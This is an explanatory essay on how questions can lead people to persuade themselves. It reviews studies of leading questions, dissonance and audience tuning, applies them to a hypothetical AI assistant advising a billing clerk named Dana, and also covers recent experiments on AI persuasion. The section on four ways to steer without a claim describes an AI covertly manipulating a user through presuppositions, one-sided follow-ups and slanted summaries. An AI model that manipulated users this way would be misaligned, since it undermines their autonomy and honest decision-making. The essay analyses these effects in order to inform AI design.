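# How AI Questions Can Lead People to Persuade Themselves

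## How a question can change the mind of the person who answers it

Self-persuasion is a change of attitude caused by reasons that a person produces rather than receives from someone else. Social psychologists have studied it for decades, usually by having people argue for a position, or describe something to a listener, and then measuring what they believe. Questions are a simple way to trigger it, because an answer often contains a reason, and the person who gives the reason may become more convinced by it. Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing rely on this when they ask questions that draw out a client's own reasons for change, as do Socratic teachers when they question pupils towards a conclusion instead of announcing it. Questions can also do harm, as when the wording of a police interview changes what a witness remembers.

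AI chatbots now also ask people questions, as tutors, coaches and interviewers, but research on AI persuasion has paid more attention to what chatbots assert. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to October 2025, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. Much of the work it covers concerns AI that argues a case, through short arguments for a carbon tax or an assault weapons ban, campaign messages or live debates. But the definition doesn't require a claim, and an AI with an aim could pursue it by asking questions. How well that works is unsettled. Studies have long found that coming up with reasons can change a person's own attitudes, but in the large AI trials so far, systems that supplied facts persuaded more than systems that drew out people's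 own views.

### One conversation in three versions

Suppose Dana, who has worked in a hospital's billing office for nine years, asks an AI assistant whether she should leave her job. She mentions her salary and says her manager passed her over for promotion in the spring. The conversation could go three ways.

In one version, the AI answers Dana, "You should leave. Your pay is below the going rate, and your manager is unlikely to promote you now." The AI has supplied both the conclusion and the reasons for it. Dana may accept them, but she can also look up the going rate or reply that the pension makes up the difference.

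In another version, the AI asks questions instead of making a recommendation. It starts with "What are you giving up by staying?" Dana writes that she gets home too late to eat with her daughter, and that she gave up an evening course she had been enjoying. The AI asks which of those bothers her more, and then what she would do with her evenings if she had them back. A few messages later, Dana writes that she thinks she has to leave. She gave every reason herself, but the AI's questions steered her toward reasons to leave.

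The AI could instead ask open questions about both sides, such as what Dana gets from the job, what she gives up for it, and what would make her stay another year or leave. She would mention the evenings again, but also two colleagues she would miss and a pension she can keep if she stays another eighteen months. These reasons are also her own, and some favor staying while others favor leaving.

Any of these conversations can end with Dana resigning, and resigning may be the right thing for her to do, so we can't tell them apart by the outcome alone. If we check whether the AI made claims, we can identify the AI that told her to leave, but we still can't distinguish the one that asked one-sided questions from the one that asked even-handed questions.

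If Dana's view shifts when the AI asks "What is staying costing you?", that is self-persuasion, because she decides to go for reasons she brought up herself, the dinners and the course. The AI's question is a leading question, meaning one whose wording or selection favours one answer. Selection matters as much as wording. "What would you do with your evenings?" is not leading by itself, but it becomes leading in a series of questions that leaves out what she would lose by going. The question about staying also has a presupposition, which is something a question takes for granted and a person accepts by answering in the ordinary way. Whatever loss Dana names, she has accepted that she is losing something by staying.

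Elaboration is effortful thinking about an issue or message, including the thoughts a person adds to it. Dana is elaborating if, while composing a reply, she works out something nobody told her, such as that the course is worth more to her than the overtime pay. The saying-is-believing effect is people's tendency to remember and judge something in line with how they described it to a listener. Suppose Dana senses that the AI is sympathetic to her leaving her job, and writes that the office "eats my evenings", although she stays late only two days a week. If the effect holds for her, she will later remember the job as worse than it was.

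### Four ways to steer without a claim

A questioner who wants Dana to leave but never says so can still influence the decision in at least four ways: by choosing what the questions presuppose, which side they ask about, which answers to follow up on, and how to summarize Dana's answers.

Presuppositions are hard to reject because they remain even when the sentence containing them is denied. "Dana regrets staying", "Dana does not regret staying" and "Does Dana regret staying?" all take for granted that she stayed. A listener who did not know this usually adds it to what both parties accept, without objecting. Philosophers of language call this accommodation, and persuaders seem to use it heavily. *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2021) reports an analysis of eight kinds of text, totalling about a million characters. Implicit constructions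 with doubtful content, including presuppositions, took up 21% of the political speeches and 0.08% of the university lessons. These figures indicate how often speakers use such constructions, but they are little evidence of whether the constructions work.

*Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) describes an experiment on how questions affect which side of a person comes across. The researchers taped interviews in which one female student questioned another. Six questions probed for extroversion, such as what she would do to liven up a party, and six probed for introversion, such as when she had felt left out. Every respondent answered both sets. Male undergraduates then listened to the tapes and rated the respondent from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted). The average rating was 5.25 among those who heard the extrovert questions and answers, and 3.66 among those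 who heard the introvert ones. A control group that knew only some background facts about the respondent gave an average of 4.40. The same women seemed more extroverted or more introverted depending on which questions the listeners heard, though nobody had lied. Most people have been lively at some party and left out of some group, and they can recall whichever experience a question asks about.

Unlike the raters in that experiment, who were bystanders, Dana is answering the questions. Fazio, Effrein and Falender had found in 1981 that such questions also affect the person answering them. People who answered questions about extroverted events in their lives came to see themselves as more extroverted and behaved that way socially, while questions about introverted events had the opposite effect.

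The influence of follow-ups is harder to spot, because each one can be neutral on its own. Suppose Dana lists three complaints about her job and two things she likes. If an AI writes "tell me more" after each complaint and passes over the rest, she will write three more paragraphs about the complaints and nothing more about what she likes. She raised all five points herself, but she spent more time on the complaints. If dwelling on a point makes it more persuasive, that may be enough to shift her view of the job.

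An AI's summary can also change what a person said. "So the job is taking your evenings, and only the pension keeps you there" is close to what Dana wrote, but it leaves out her two colleagues and makes the pension sound like a trap. If she replies "yes, I suppose so", she has taken on the AI's wording as her own position. People often miss much cruder distortions of their own views. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes the original experiment on choice blindness, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes presented the other face as their pick. Participants often failed to notice. Strandberg and colleagues applied the same method to political attitudes. Swapping an answer is a bigger change than slanting a summary, so the parallel is loose, but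 it suggests that people keep poor track of what they have just said they prefer.

A questioner can do all of this without meaning to, because they have to choose what to ask next and what to leave out of a summary.

### When thinking more helps a persuader, and when it hurts

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, implies that a persuader should not always want people to think harder, even though thinking produces reasons. Petty (2020) describes the model as a continuum from low to high thinking. People towards the high end treat information as arguments and judge whether it is relevant and valid, while people towards the low end rely on simpler cues, such as whether they like the speaker. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) called the thoughtful way of changing one's mind the central route, and included under it approaches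 that stress arguments people generate for themselves.

In this model, more thinking pushes a person further in whichever direction most of their thoughts point. Suppose that three out of every four thoughts a person has about a proposal are favourable. After four thoughts, favourable ones outnumber unfavourable ones by two, and after twelve, by six. If three out of four are unfavourable, the same extra thinking takes the balance from two against to six against. More thinking therefore helps a persuader with good material but hurts one with poor material.

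Petty and Cacioppo applied this idea to ordinary messages as well. In their view, when an outside argument persuades someone, it does so through the thoughts the person has in response. This makes receiving a reason harder to distinguish from producing one. When Dana reads that her pay is below the going rate, for example, she still has to work out what that means.

Rhetorical questions are a good test case because they change the form of a message without changing its arguments. Macqueen (1985), in *The Effects of Three Levels of Rhetorical Questions on Information Processing*, describes a 1972 experiment in which Dolf Zillmann had people listen to a defence attorney's closing arguments and then propose a prison term. Listeners who heard the arguments summed up as questions ("But did he ever use his knife as a weapon before?") proposed 2.7 years on average, compared with 3.8 years for those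 who heard statements. A follow-up two years later did not reproduce the result.

In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker tried to work out when such questions help. They told students that they were judging the broadcast quality of a radio editorial. The editorial argued for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. The design crossed three factors with two levels each, which gives eight conditions: the topic mattered to the listener a lot or a little, the arguments were strong or weak, and the speaker summed them up in statements or in six rhetorical questions. Afterwards the students rated the exam proposal and listed the thoughts they had had while listening. The effect of the questions depended on both of the other factors:

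| How much the topic mattered | Questions added to strong arguments | Questions added to weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A little | More favourable thoughts, more persuasion | More unfavourable thoughts, less persuasion |
| A lot | Fewer favourable thoughts, less persuasion | Fewer unfavourable thoughts, more persuasion |

The top row is the model's central prediction. Students with little at stake were not thinking hard until the questions prompted them to, and thinking favoured the side with the stronger case. Explaining the bottom row also requires the idea that students with a lot at stake were already thinking and the questions interrupted them. The interruption made good arguments less persuasive and bad ones more so.

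Macqueen tried to extend one cell of that table, the one with strong arguments and a lot at stake. In a master's thesis with 86 undergraduates, Macqueen used messages with zero, three or six rhetorical questions and predicted that more questions would reduce both persuasion and thinking. Neither prediction held. On a scale from −4 to +4, attitudes to the exam averaged 1.44 with no questions, 2.51 with three and 1.47 with six, and these differences were not statistically significant. Six questions produced the most thinking about the message, where the interruption account predicts the least, and much of the additional thinking consisted of counterarguments. The study was small and used a reworded message, so it does not overturn the 1981 result, but it makes the interruption account look less secure. It also fits the broad principle, since the group with the fewest counterarguments had the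 most favourable attitudes.

A question in a radio editorial can break a listener's train of thought, presumably because the recording continues without waiting for an answer. A chatbot waits for a reply, so its questions may well prompt thought without interrupting it. If so, the effect of "What is staying costing you?" on Dana should depend on what comes to mind when she tries to answer. If she immediately thinks of the missed dinners, the question pushes her towards leaving. If she thinks for a while and comes up with only minor problems, such as the parking, she may conclude that the job is better than she had supposed. The question would then give her a reason to stay, even if the questioner wanted her to leave.

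### Why the answerer may not notice

If the AI had told Dana to leave, she would have known that it had a view and could have argued with it. Lombardi Vallauri bases a general account on this difference. An assertion is an open attempt to change someone's beliefs, and people who notice such an attempt start checking it. The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins called the equivalent in animal communication "sales-resistance". People are less resistant to conclusions they feel they have reached themselves. The account concerns implicit content in statements, but it can be extended to questions. A leading question gives Dana no claim to dispute, and it would be odd for her to demand evidence for reasons from her own life.

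Part of this account faces a problem. If people accept presuppositions without scrutiny, their brains should do less work on them than on assertions. Lombardi Vallauri acknowledges that neurophysiological studies have found more work instead, and suggests that fitting new presupposed content into the conversation uses up attention people would need to scrutinize it. That could be right, but it means the theory can now accommodate either result.

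The interview experiment gives more direct evidence that people overlook the bias in a question once they hear the answer. Students who heard only the leading questions recognised them as biased, rating them 5.24 on a 7-point scale. Students who also heard the answers rated the questions no more biased than did a control group that had heard no interview. In a second experiment, Swann and colleagues told listeners that the interviewer had drawn the questions from a fishbowl. These listeners inferred nothing from the questions, but they still took the answers those questions had produced at face value.

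Again, these were bystanders. The person answering might be more alert, since she knows what she left out, or less alert, since she has no reason to suspect herself. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) lends some support to the second possibility, because a person who doesn't notice that her belief has changed won't ask what changed it.

People sometimes resist a leading question. Swann and colleagues mention an interview in which a very introverted person, when asked how to liven up a party, replied, "I have never been to a party in my life." They thought such replies were extremely rare. Swann later gave resistance more weight, noting that although most people in this line of research behaved as others expected, some "vehemently resisted" the labels. Dana, too, can answer that she loses nothing by staying. She is most likely to do so if her view of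 the job is already firm, so leading questions would be most effective on people who are undecided.

None of these experiments involved an AI, so applying their findings to AI is a hypothesis. It has three parts, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right. First, one-sided questions should leave people closer to the favoured side than balanced questions do. Second, people who change their minds should tend to credit themselves for the change and see the questioner as neutral. The third and most ambitious part is that reasons people produce themselves should move them further than the same reasons stated by the AI. This last part may not carry over to real conversations, because an AI that argues can offer reasons the person doesn't already have. If the hospital is about to close its billing office and Dana hasn't heard, the AI could tell her in one sentence, but no question about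 her evenings would bring that fact out.

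## People who argue for a view and come to hold it

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied self-persuasion by asking people to argue for something they don't believe, a method called counter-attitudinal advocacy. It is more overt than a chatbot's question, because the experimenter picks the side and the participant knows it. But the participant still has to think of reasons, as Dana does when an AI asks what she is giving up by staying in her job.

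### Improvising a speech

Irving Janis and Bert King published two early experiments of this kind, in 1954 and 1956, which Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) summarise in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. Some participants had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. Others only listened to the speech, and a third group read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. The improvisers' opinions moved further towards the view in the speech than those of the listeners or the readers.

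The readers had also spoken in favour of a view they rejected, so speaking alone can't explain the difference between them and the improvisers. The improvisers also had to come up with arguments, and Janis and King thought they convinced themselves by doing so. Festinger and Carlsmith, who favoured a different explanation, called the evidence for this one "not altogether conclusive".

King and Janis also suggested in 1956 that improvising an argument lowers people's resistance to it. People who hear an unwelcome argument may doubt the speaker, worry about what agreeing would commit them to, or think of objections. They have less opportunity to do this when they are busy making the argument themselves. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, tested the part about objections in two experiments, one with speeches and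 one with letters, in which some students improvised a case against their own view and others read one. The improvisers tended to come up with more objections than the readers, and their attitudes did not change more overall. Improvising changed attitudes more than reading did only among students whom Little had also told to look for counterarguments.

These failures matter because the advantage of improvising is the best early evidence that producing a reason persuades people more than receiving it. Little listed six studies from 1954 to 1965 that had found the advantage, and three more in which the change also lasted longer. The effect seems real, but researchers can't reliably produce it.

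In 1999, the social psychologist Elliot Aronson argued that self-persuasion goes deeper and lasts longer than direct persuasion, because nobody is openly trying to convince the person and the motive for changing seems to come from within. If Aronson is right, this advantage depends on people not feeling that someone is steering them. An AI's one-sided questions could steer people without their noticing.

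### Why arguing might change the arguer

Psychologists disagree about why people come to hold a view they have argued for. One explanation, called biased scanning, is that they search for reasons on only one side. A student who has to argue for higher tuition fees looks for reasons to raise them and, for the time being, stops looking for reasons not to. When someone then asks for her opinion, the reasons in favour are the ones on her mind.

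Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, lists this explanation alongside several others, including "hand-tailoring", the idea that people can build the argument that works best on themselves. Greenwald then showed that people can start to shift before they have argued. Fifty students at Ohio State University said whether they preferred a general college education or a specialised one that prepares people for a career. Greenwald told each student which side to defend in an essay, then had them judge ten arguments, five for each side, as valid or invalid. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others. Students who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments from one side as from the other.

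The assignment affected students' opinions even though the experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialised education, students who had started out preferring a general education averaged 10.15 if they expected to argue against it and 6.87 if they expected to defend it. Among those who had started out preferring specialised education, the gap was only about one point. The students who expected to switch sides had dropped their usual bias towards their own view, rather than searching in a biased way, and this left them open to arguments they would otherwise have dismissed. Timing also matters, since Little reports that Greenwald found no such shift when students saw the opposing material just before learning which side they had to take.

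Leon Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together, such as "I believe the fees are too high" and "I have just said they should go up". People can relieve it by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith treat dissonance as depending on D/(D + C), where D stands for everything that clashes with what the person said and C for everything that fits with it, including any reward for saying it. If D is 4 and a small reward makes C 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a large reward makes C 12, the ratio falls to 0.25. A bigger reward should therefore change people's opinions less.

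To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male Stanford students spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, who was working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no one anything, −0.05 among those paid twenty dollars, and +1.35 among those paid one dollar. There were only 20 students in each group, but the result is hard to explain if people persuade themselves simply by arguing for a view, because the students paid twenty dollars should have had more reason to put effort into it.

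The psychologist Daryl Bem thought people could come to hold a view this way without feeling any discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people with weak or unclear attitudes work out what they think by looking at what they do, much as an onlooker would. A student who praised a dull task for a dollar can't explain his praise by the money, so he concludes that he must have liked the task. Bem supported this by describing the experiment to observers, who made the same inference about the student without sharing any discomfort he may have felt.

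Suppose an AI asks Dana to list reasons for leaving her job. The three explanations make different predictions about what will happen to her view:

| What varies | Biased search | Dissonance | Self-perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tells her to answer instead of inviting her to | No difference, if she looks equally hard | Less change | Less change |
| She has no firm view to begin with | Change, if reasons to leave come to mind | Little change, because little clashes with her answer | Most change |
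| She feels uneasy as she types | Not needed for change | Should go with change | Not needed for change |

Of these explanations, biased search should worry designers most, because it can happen even when people have no firm view that their answer contradicts and don't feel they answered freely. Designers might counter it by also asking for reasons on the other side.

### Free choice and essay-writing, retested

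Later dissonance researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of the reward. Students who wrote an essay against their own view seemed to change their minds more if the experimenter had stressed that writing it was their choice. This method, called "induced compliance", became the standard way to study dissonance, and many theorists came to regard free choice as essential. But the samples were small. A 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had ten students in each group and reported an effect size, *d*, of 2.40, meaning the group averages were 2.4 standard deviations apart. Effects in social psychology are usually less than half a standard deviation.

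Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 students. In most places the students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. An experimenter reminded one group that they could refuse and asked them to sign a form, and they then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the rise. A second group wrote the same kind of essay but was simply told to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to look into. Most of the students had rated the fee rise in a survey at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how each person's rating changed.

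The reminder made students feel freer to refuse: they rated their freedom at 6.50 out of 9, against 4.44 for those under instruction. But it had no detectable effect on their opinions. On a nine-point scale, support for higher fees rose by 1.00 points among students who were free to refuse and by 0.97 among those under instruction. It rose by 0.47 among students who wrote about other topics, so arguing for higher fees increased support by about half a point more than writing about something else (*d* = 0.31).

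This is evidence that writing the arguments changes people's attitudes, at least for a few minutes, but the change was modest. Students who had argued for higher fees while free to refuse were still firmly against them afterwards, with an average rating of 2.60 out of 9. The group that had not argued for higher fees moved about half as far. Perhaps hearing that a committee was considering a rise made it seem less outlandish, or ratings near the bottom of a scale tend to go up when people give them a second time.

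The researchers considered all three explanations. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory". Students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about something else, which self-perception theory doesn't predict. But if discomfort drove the change, the most uncomfortable students should have moved furthest towards favouring the rise. Instead, within the group that was free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable. This doesn't rule out dissonance, since students who hated the idea from the start would probably both feel worse and stay opposed. Vaidis and colleagues accept that students may have persuaded themselves by thinking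 of reasons. Being free to refuse had no effect, as a biased search for reasons would predict.

If the finding about choice carries over to AI assistants, telling people "feel free to skip this question" would not protect them, because the question would be just as influential as if the assistant had simply said "list three reasons." The experiment doesn't show whether people's own reasons persuade them more than someone else's, because no group read arguments for higher fees that another person had written. Janis and King had made a comparison of that sort, which is the one that matters for deciding whether an AI should ask people for reasons or supply them.

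### Arguing with a chatbot

An experiment with an AI comes closer to that comparison, and its result counted against self-persuasion. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, recruited 527 Republicans and Democrats in the United States. Of these, 469 exchanged arguments with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and 58 wrote an essay alone. In half of the design, people argued for their own view, and in the other half they argued against it. The topics in the first session were postal voting, federal health policies, unionisation, and oil and gas drilling.

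People in the chatbot groups imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party and had to take the opposite side. The AI opened with a provocative remark, and they then went through up to three rounds of presenting an argument, responding and wrapping up. The typical conversation lasted 16 minutes. The AI debated to win with some participants and looked for common ground with others. Some could earn an extra £1 for changing the AI's mind or showing it a blind spot. The researchers invited people back two weeks later for a second session on a new topic, and 350 completed it.

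Zhu and colleagues found that immediately after the conversation, people who had defended their own position felt warmer towards their opponents (*d* = 0.21) and had shifted further towards the opposing position (*d* = 0.20) than people who had argued against their own position. The researchers had expected arguing against one's own view to do more to reduce hostility towards the other side, as studies of classroom debates and research on self-persuasion had suggested.

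People who defended their own view seem to have been swayed by the AI's objections, rather than by the act of defending it. Suppose Maria supports postal voting. If her task was to defend it, she spent a quarter of an hour reading the AI's fluent objections. If her task was to attack it, she had to come up with the objections herself, while the AI gave her good arguments for what she already believed. The AI's reasons for changing her mind worked better than her own. Zhu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and attribute part of the effect to persuasion by the AI. The comparison with people who wrote alone supports this. Among those who defended their own view, arguing with an AI produced a larger shift towards the other side than writing an essay did (*d* = 0.43). It produced no larger shift among those who argued against their own view.

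The AI may even have hindered self-persuasion. People who argued against their own view with the chatbot afterwards reported understanding the other side less well than people who wrote the same kind of essay alone (*d* = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing an apparently knowledgeable AI defend their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. Consistent with that suspicion, people who argued against themselves did better on several measures when the AI looked for common ground than when it tried to win. Very few people wrote essays, though, so comparisons with them are uncertain.

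Some people were also reluctant to switch sides, and about 17% of those assigned to argue against their own view never argued against the AI. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, which probably made the effect of switching sides look smaller than it was. The pattern was similar without them, though the sample was smaller. The £1 bonus did not change how people who argued against themselves felt about their opponents. That result shows no sign of a better search for reasons or of reduced dissonance, but £1 is a small addition to the roughly $24 an hour the researchers were already paying.

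One finding hints that self-generated arguments may work more slowly. Zhu and colleagues also measured people's general tendency to see things from another person's perspective. This tendency rose slightly among those who had argued against their own view with the AI, but only in the two weeks between sessions, not during them. The researchers compare this to a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget why they discounted it before they forget the message itself. In this case, people would have forgotten the AI's counterarguments but remembered their own arguments. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they tested several outcomes over several periods without correcting for the number of tests. A third of the participants had dropped out, only ten essay writers were left for comparison, and there was no significant overall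 gain by the end of the study. Most importantly, the finding concerns empathy, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinion about postal voting changed later.

The experiment also does not rule out that an AI could change minds by asking questions. The chatbot took a side in every conversation, so the experiment did not test an AI that asks questions and withholds its own arguments, as one trained in motivational interviewing would. The result supports only the claim that when people have to argue against their own view while an articulate opponent defends it, their own reasons move them less than an AI's reasons would have.

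### When people argue back

Defending postal voting may have protected Maria to some extent. People who build a case for the other side can come to believe it, and the same process can strengthen a view they already hold when they argue for it. Studies of AI persuasion that look only at the chatbot's messages leave this out.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of studies by Tomaino and Jung on what people say back in a discussion. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to persuade each person of the opposite of their starting position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

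The reason seems to be what people believe about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many explained that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in its code. Someone who disagrees with a friend has two reasons to argue, to defend her own view and to change her friend's. If she thinks an AI can't change its mind, she has only the first reason to argue with it. Tomaino concludes that people became more open to the AI's position because they produced fewer counterarguments. But the studies, as Tomaino describes them, varied what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued. The label could also have affected how much people trusted the replies, so it is less certain that arguing less made people easier to persuade than that the label had an effect.

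This is compatible with the results on postal voting and drilling, where people had to argue with an AI and still moved towards its position, because every participant who faced opposition in that experiment was told to answer it. We don't know how far Maria would have moved if she had only read the AI's objections. If Tomaino is right, she would have moved further.

### Conditions that favour self-persuasion

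Asking for reasons is most likely to change someone's mind when the reasons come easily. Müller, van Someren and colleagues found that people were more willing to help when they could easily think of arguments for helping. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that self-generated arguments lose their advantage over other people's as they become harder to produce. This may partly explain why their participants gained so little, at least at first, from attacking their own politics in front of an opponent. Dana's task is much easier because she can describe the dinners she misses without any research, and nobody is contradicting her.

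People are also more likely to persuade themselves with reasons they feel they could hold. The Institute for Public Relations summarises research in which people came up with arguments against their own view of a policy. Those who first imagined being an opponent changed their attitudes less than those who did not, but the change was greater when they imagined someone who shared their values. Asking a conservative why a fellow conservative might support a carbon tax should therefore have more effect than asking why an environmental campaigner would. *Self-Generated Persuasion*, by Petty and two colleagues, found that the effect also depends on whether people are trying to convince themselves or someone else, and on how much effort they expect that to take. A chatbot's question usually doesn't specify whom the person should convince. Dana may be explaining her situation to the AI or working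 out for herself whether to go.

Applying little pressure should help as well, but the kind of pressure matters. In the large replication, telling students to write instead of leaving it up to them did not weaken the effect. Those students had no reason to think that the experimenter cared what they believed about tuition fees, since the committee supposedly already had arguments against the rise and needed arguments for it. Aronson's argument concerns a different sort of pressure, the sense that someone wants to change your mind. After the two failed experiments, Little similarly suggested that improvising may help only when the person behind the request doesn't seem to want to exploit anyone. By this reasoning, an AI could insist on an answer without losing influence, but it would lose influence if Dana realised that all its questions favoured the same view.

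The remaining condition is that nothing prompts the person to argue back. If an AI says "I think you should leave. What do you think?", it invites Dana to disagree, and she may end up more attached to her job than before. Little's second experiment weakens the evidence for this condition, because explicitly telling people to look for counterarguments neither produced more of them nor reduced attitude change. Tomaino's findings also suggest that an AI may benefit less than a person from avoiding an argument. Much of the appeal of asking is that it avoids resistance, so if people already resist a chatbot less, it gains less by asking instead of stating its case.

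## Fitting one's words to a listener, and remembering them as fact

Unlike the students told to argue for higher fees, Dana had not been assigned a side when she wrote that the office "eats my evenings". She sensed that the AI sympathised with her wish to leave and chose a phrase to match. Psychologists call fitting one's words to a listener's known attitude "audience tuning". It is ordinary tact by itself, but if Dana later remembers the job as she described it, which is known as the saying-is-believing effect, she may treat that memory as independent evidence about whether to leave.

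### Describing Michael

The psychologists Higgins and Rholes published the first experiment on the effect in 1978, and later researchers have followed their procedure closely. Participants read a short essay about a student, often called Michael, whose behaviour they could judge favourably or unfavourably. *Shared Reality* (Higgins et al., 2021) quotes a passage in which Michael always does what he has decided to do, however long it takes or hard it is, and rarely changes his mind even when he should. A reader could call him persistent or stubborn.

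The participants then describe Michael, without naming him, to another volunteer who knows him and will try to pick him out of a group. The experimenter mentions in passing that this listener likes or dislikes Michael. People who think the listener likes him tend to write "persistent", and the others tend to write "stubborn". After a delay, the experimenter asks them to write out the original essay as exactly as they can. Their versions are slanted the same way as their descriptions, although everyone read the same essay. In the 1978 study this happened even when the researchers waited two weeks before first asking for the essay.

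Higgins and Rholes also told some participants the listener's attitude and had them read the essay expecting to write a description, but never had them write it. These participants' memories showed no bias, so knowing the listener's attitude affected memory only when participants wrote the description. By analogy, if Dana noticed the AI's sympathy but closed the window without replying, her memory of the job should not change.

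Two older studies had suggested otherwise. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe one from 1958, in which Schramm and Danielson gave people arguments for and against lowering the voting age and told them they would be giving a speech to a group that favoured or opposed the change. A week later, people better remembered the arguments that suited the group, although they had not given the speech. The size of the audience may explain the difference. In a 2007 experiment, Higgins and three colleagues found that a single listener's attitude biased recall only if participants wrote the description, whereas three listeners who agreed with one another biased it even if participants didn't. Participants also trusted the three listeners' judgment more. So an audience can affect people's memory even if they write nothing, but a single stranger seems to affect it only if they write something.

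### Whether the listener seems to agree

Higgins and Rholes first explained the effect by proposing that writing "stubborn" creates a second memory of Michael alongside the memory of the essay. Because the memory of the essay fades faster, they argued, people increasingly rebuild it from their own description. Other psychologists proposed that people rehearse the details that suit the listener and neglect the rest. On either account, writing the description is enough to produce the effect, so the listener's reaction afterwards should make no difference.

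Higgins later proposed that the listener does matter, because people use the conversation to settle what Michael is really like. Shared reality is the sense of holding the same view of something as another person. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) sets four conditions for it. The two people must seem to have an inner state in common, such as a belief or feeling, and not just matching behaviour. That state must be about a particular thing. The person must want to understand the thing or to feel connected to the other person, and must feel that the connection has succeeded. Only the person's own impression counts, so they can have a shared reality with someone who privately disagrees.

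Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (2005), tested this account against the memory accounts in three experiments at the University of Cologne, with 65, 66 and 127 students. The listener was a fictitious volunteer called Armin. In the first experiment, ten minutes after students had written their descriptions, the experimenter told them either that Armin had recognised Michael from what they wrote or that he had not. In the second, Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee hairdresser, a group Cologne students had said they had little in common with. The third experiment combined both variations. Two coders, who did not know each student's condition, rated each recalled essay from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). The last column of the table gives the difference that Armin's attitude made to these ratings.

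| Experiment | Armin | News about Michael's identification | Average recall if Armin liked Michael | Average recall if Armin disliked him | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student | Success | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1 | Student | Failure | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Fellow student | None | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Trainee hairdresser | None | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Fellow student | Success | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
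| 3 | Fellow student | Failure | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | Success | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | Failure | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

Students who learned that their description had failed showed almost no bias in memory. They learned this after they had finished writing, so any effect of the writing itself on memory should have been the same in both groups. The result also doesn't fit dissonance, because a student who slants a description and then learns that it failed has more reason for discomfort, and so should have moved further towards the description. The group Armin belonged to also mattered. Students slanted their descriptions about as much for the hairdresser as for the fellow student, but in the second experiment only those who had written to a fellow student showed a reliable bias in memory.

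Trust seems to link these results. In the second and third experiments, the researchers asked students whether one could trust Armin's judgment about other people. Those who trusted him more showed more bias. In the third experiment, the tone of the description predicted the tone of the recalled essay among students with high trust (a correlation of 0.44) but not among those with low trust (0.01).

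The feedback result can also be explained more simply. If Armin knows Michael and can't recognise him from the word "stubborn", then "stubborn" may be the wrong word, and a sensible person would set it aside when trying to remember the essay, even with no wish to share anything with Armin. But this can't explain the second experiment, where nobody heard how Armin had done and 64 of the 66 students assumed he had succeeded. The evidence that trust explained the group difference was weaker in that experiment, and fell just short of statistical significance.

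### Slanting a description for money or fun

In a 2008 study by Echterhoff and three colleagues, summarised by Higgins et al., some participants could earn money by suiting their description to the listener, and others had to exaggerate it for entertainment. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than people doing the standard task. Descriptions written for entertainment averaged 3.80 for a listener who liked Michael and −4.60 for one who didn't, close to the ends of the scale. But the essays these participants recalled were almost equally positive, at 0.68 and 0.66. If writing a slanted description were enough to bias memory, their memories should have been the most biased.

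The researchers showed participants short statements and asked whether each came from the essay or from their own description. Participants whose memories were less biased were no better at telling the two apart, which suggests that people who exaggerate for a reward don't keep better track of which details they invented. These participants also hadn't reproduced more of the essay accurately, which counts against the idea that they had rehearsed it better.

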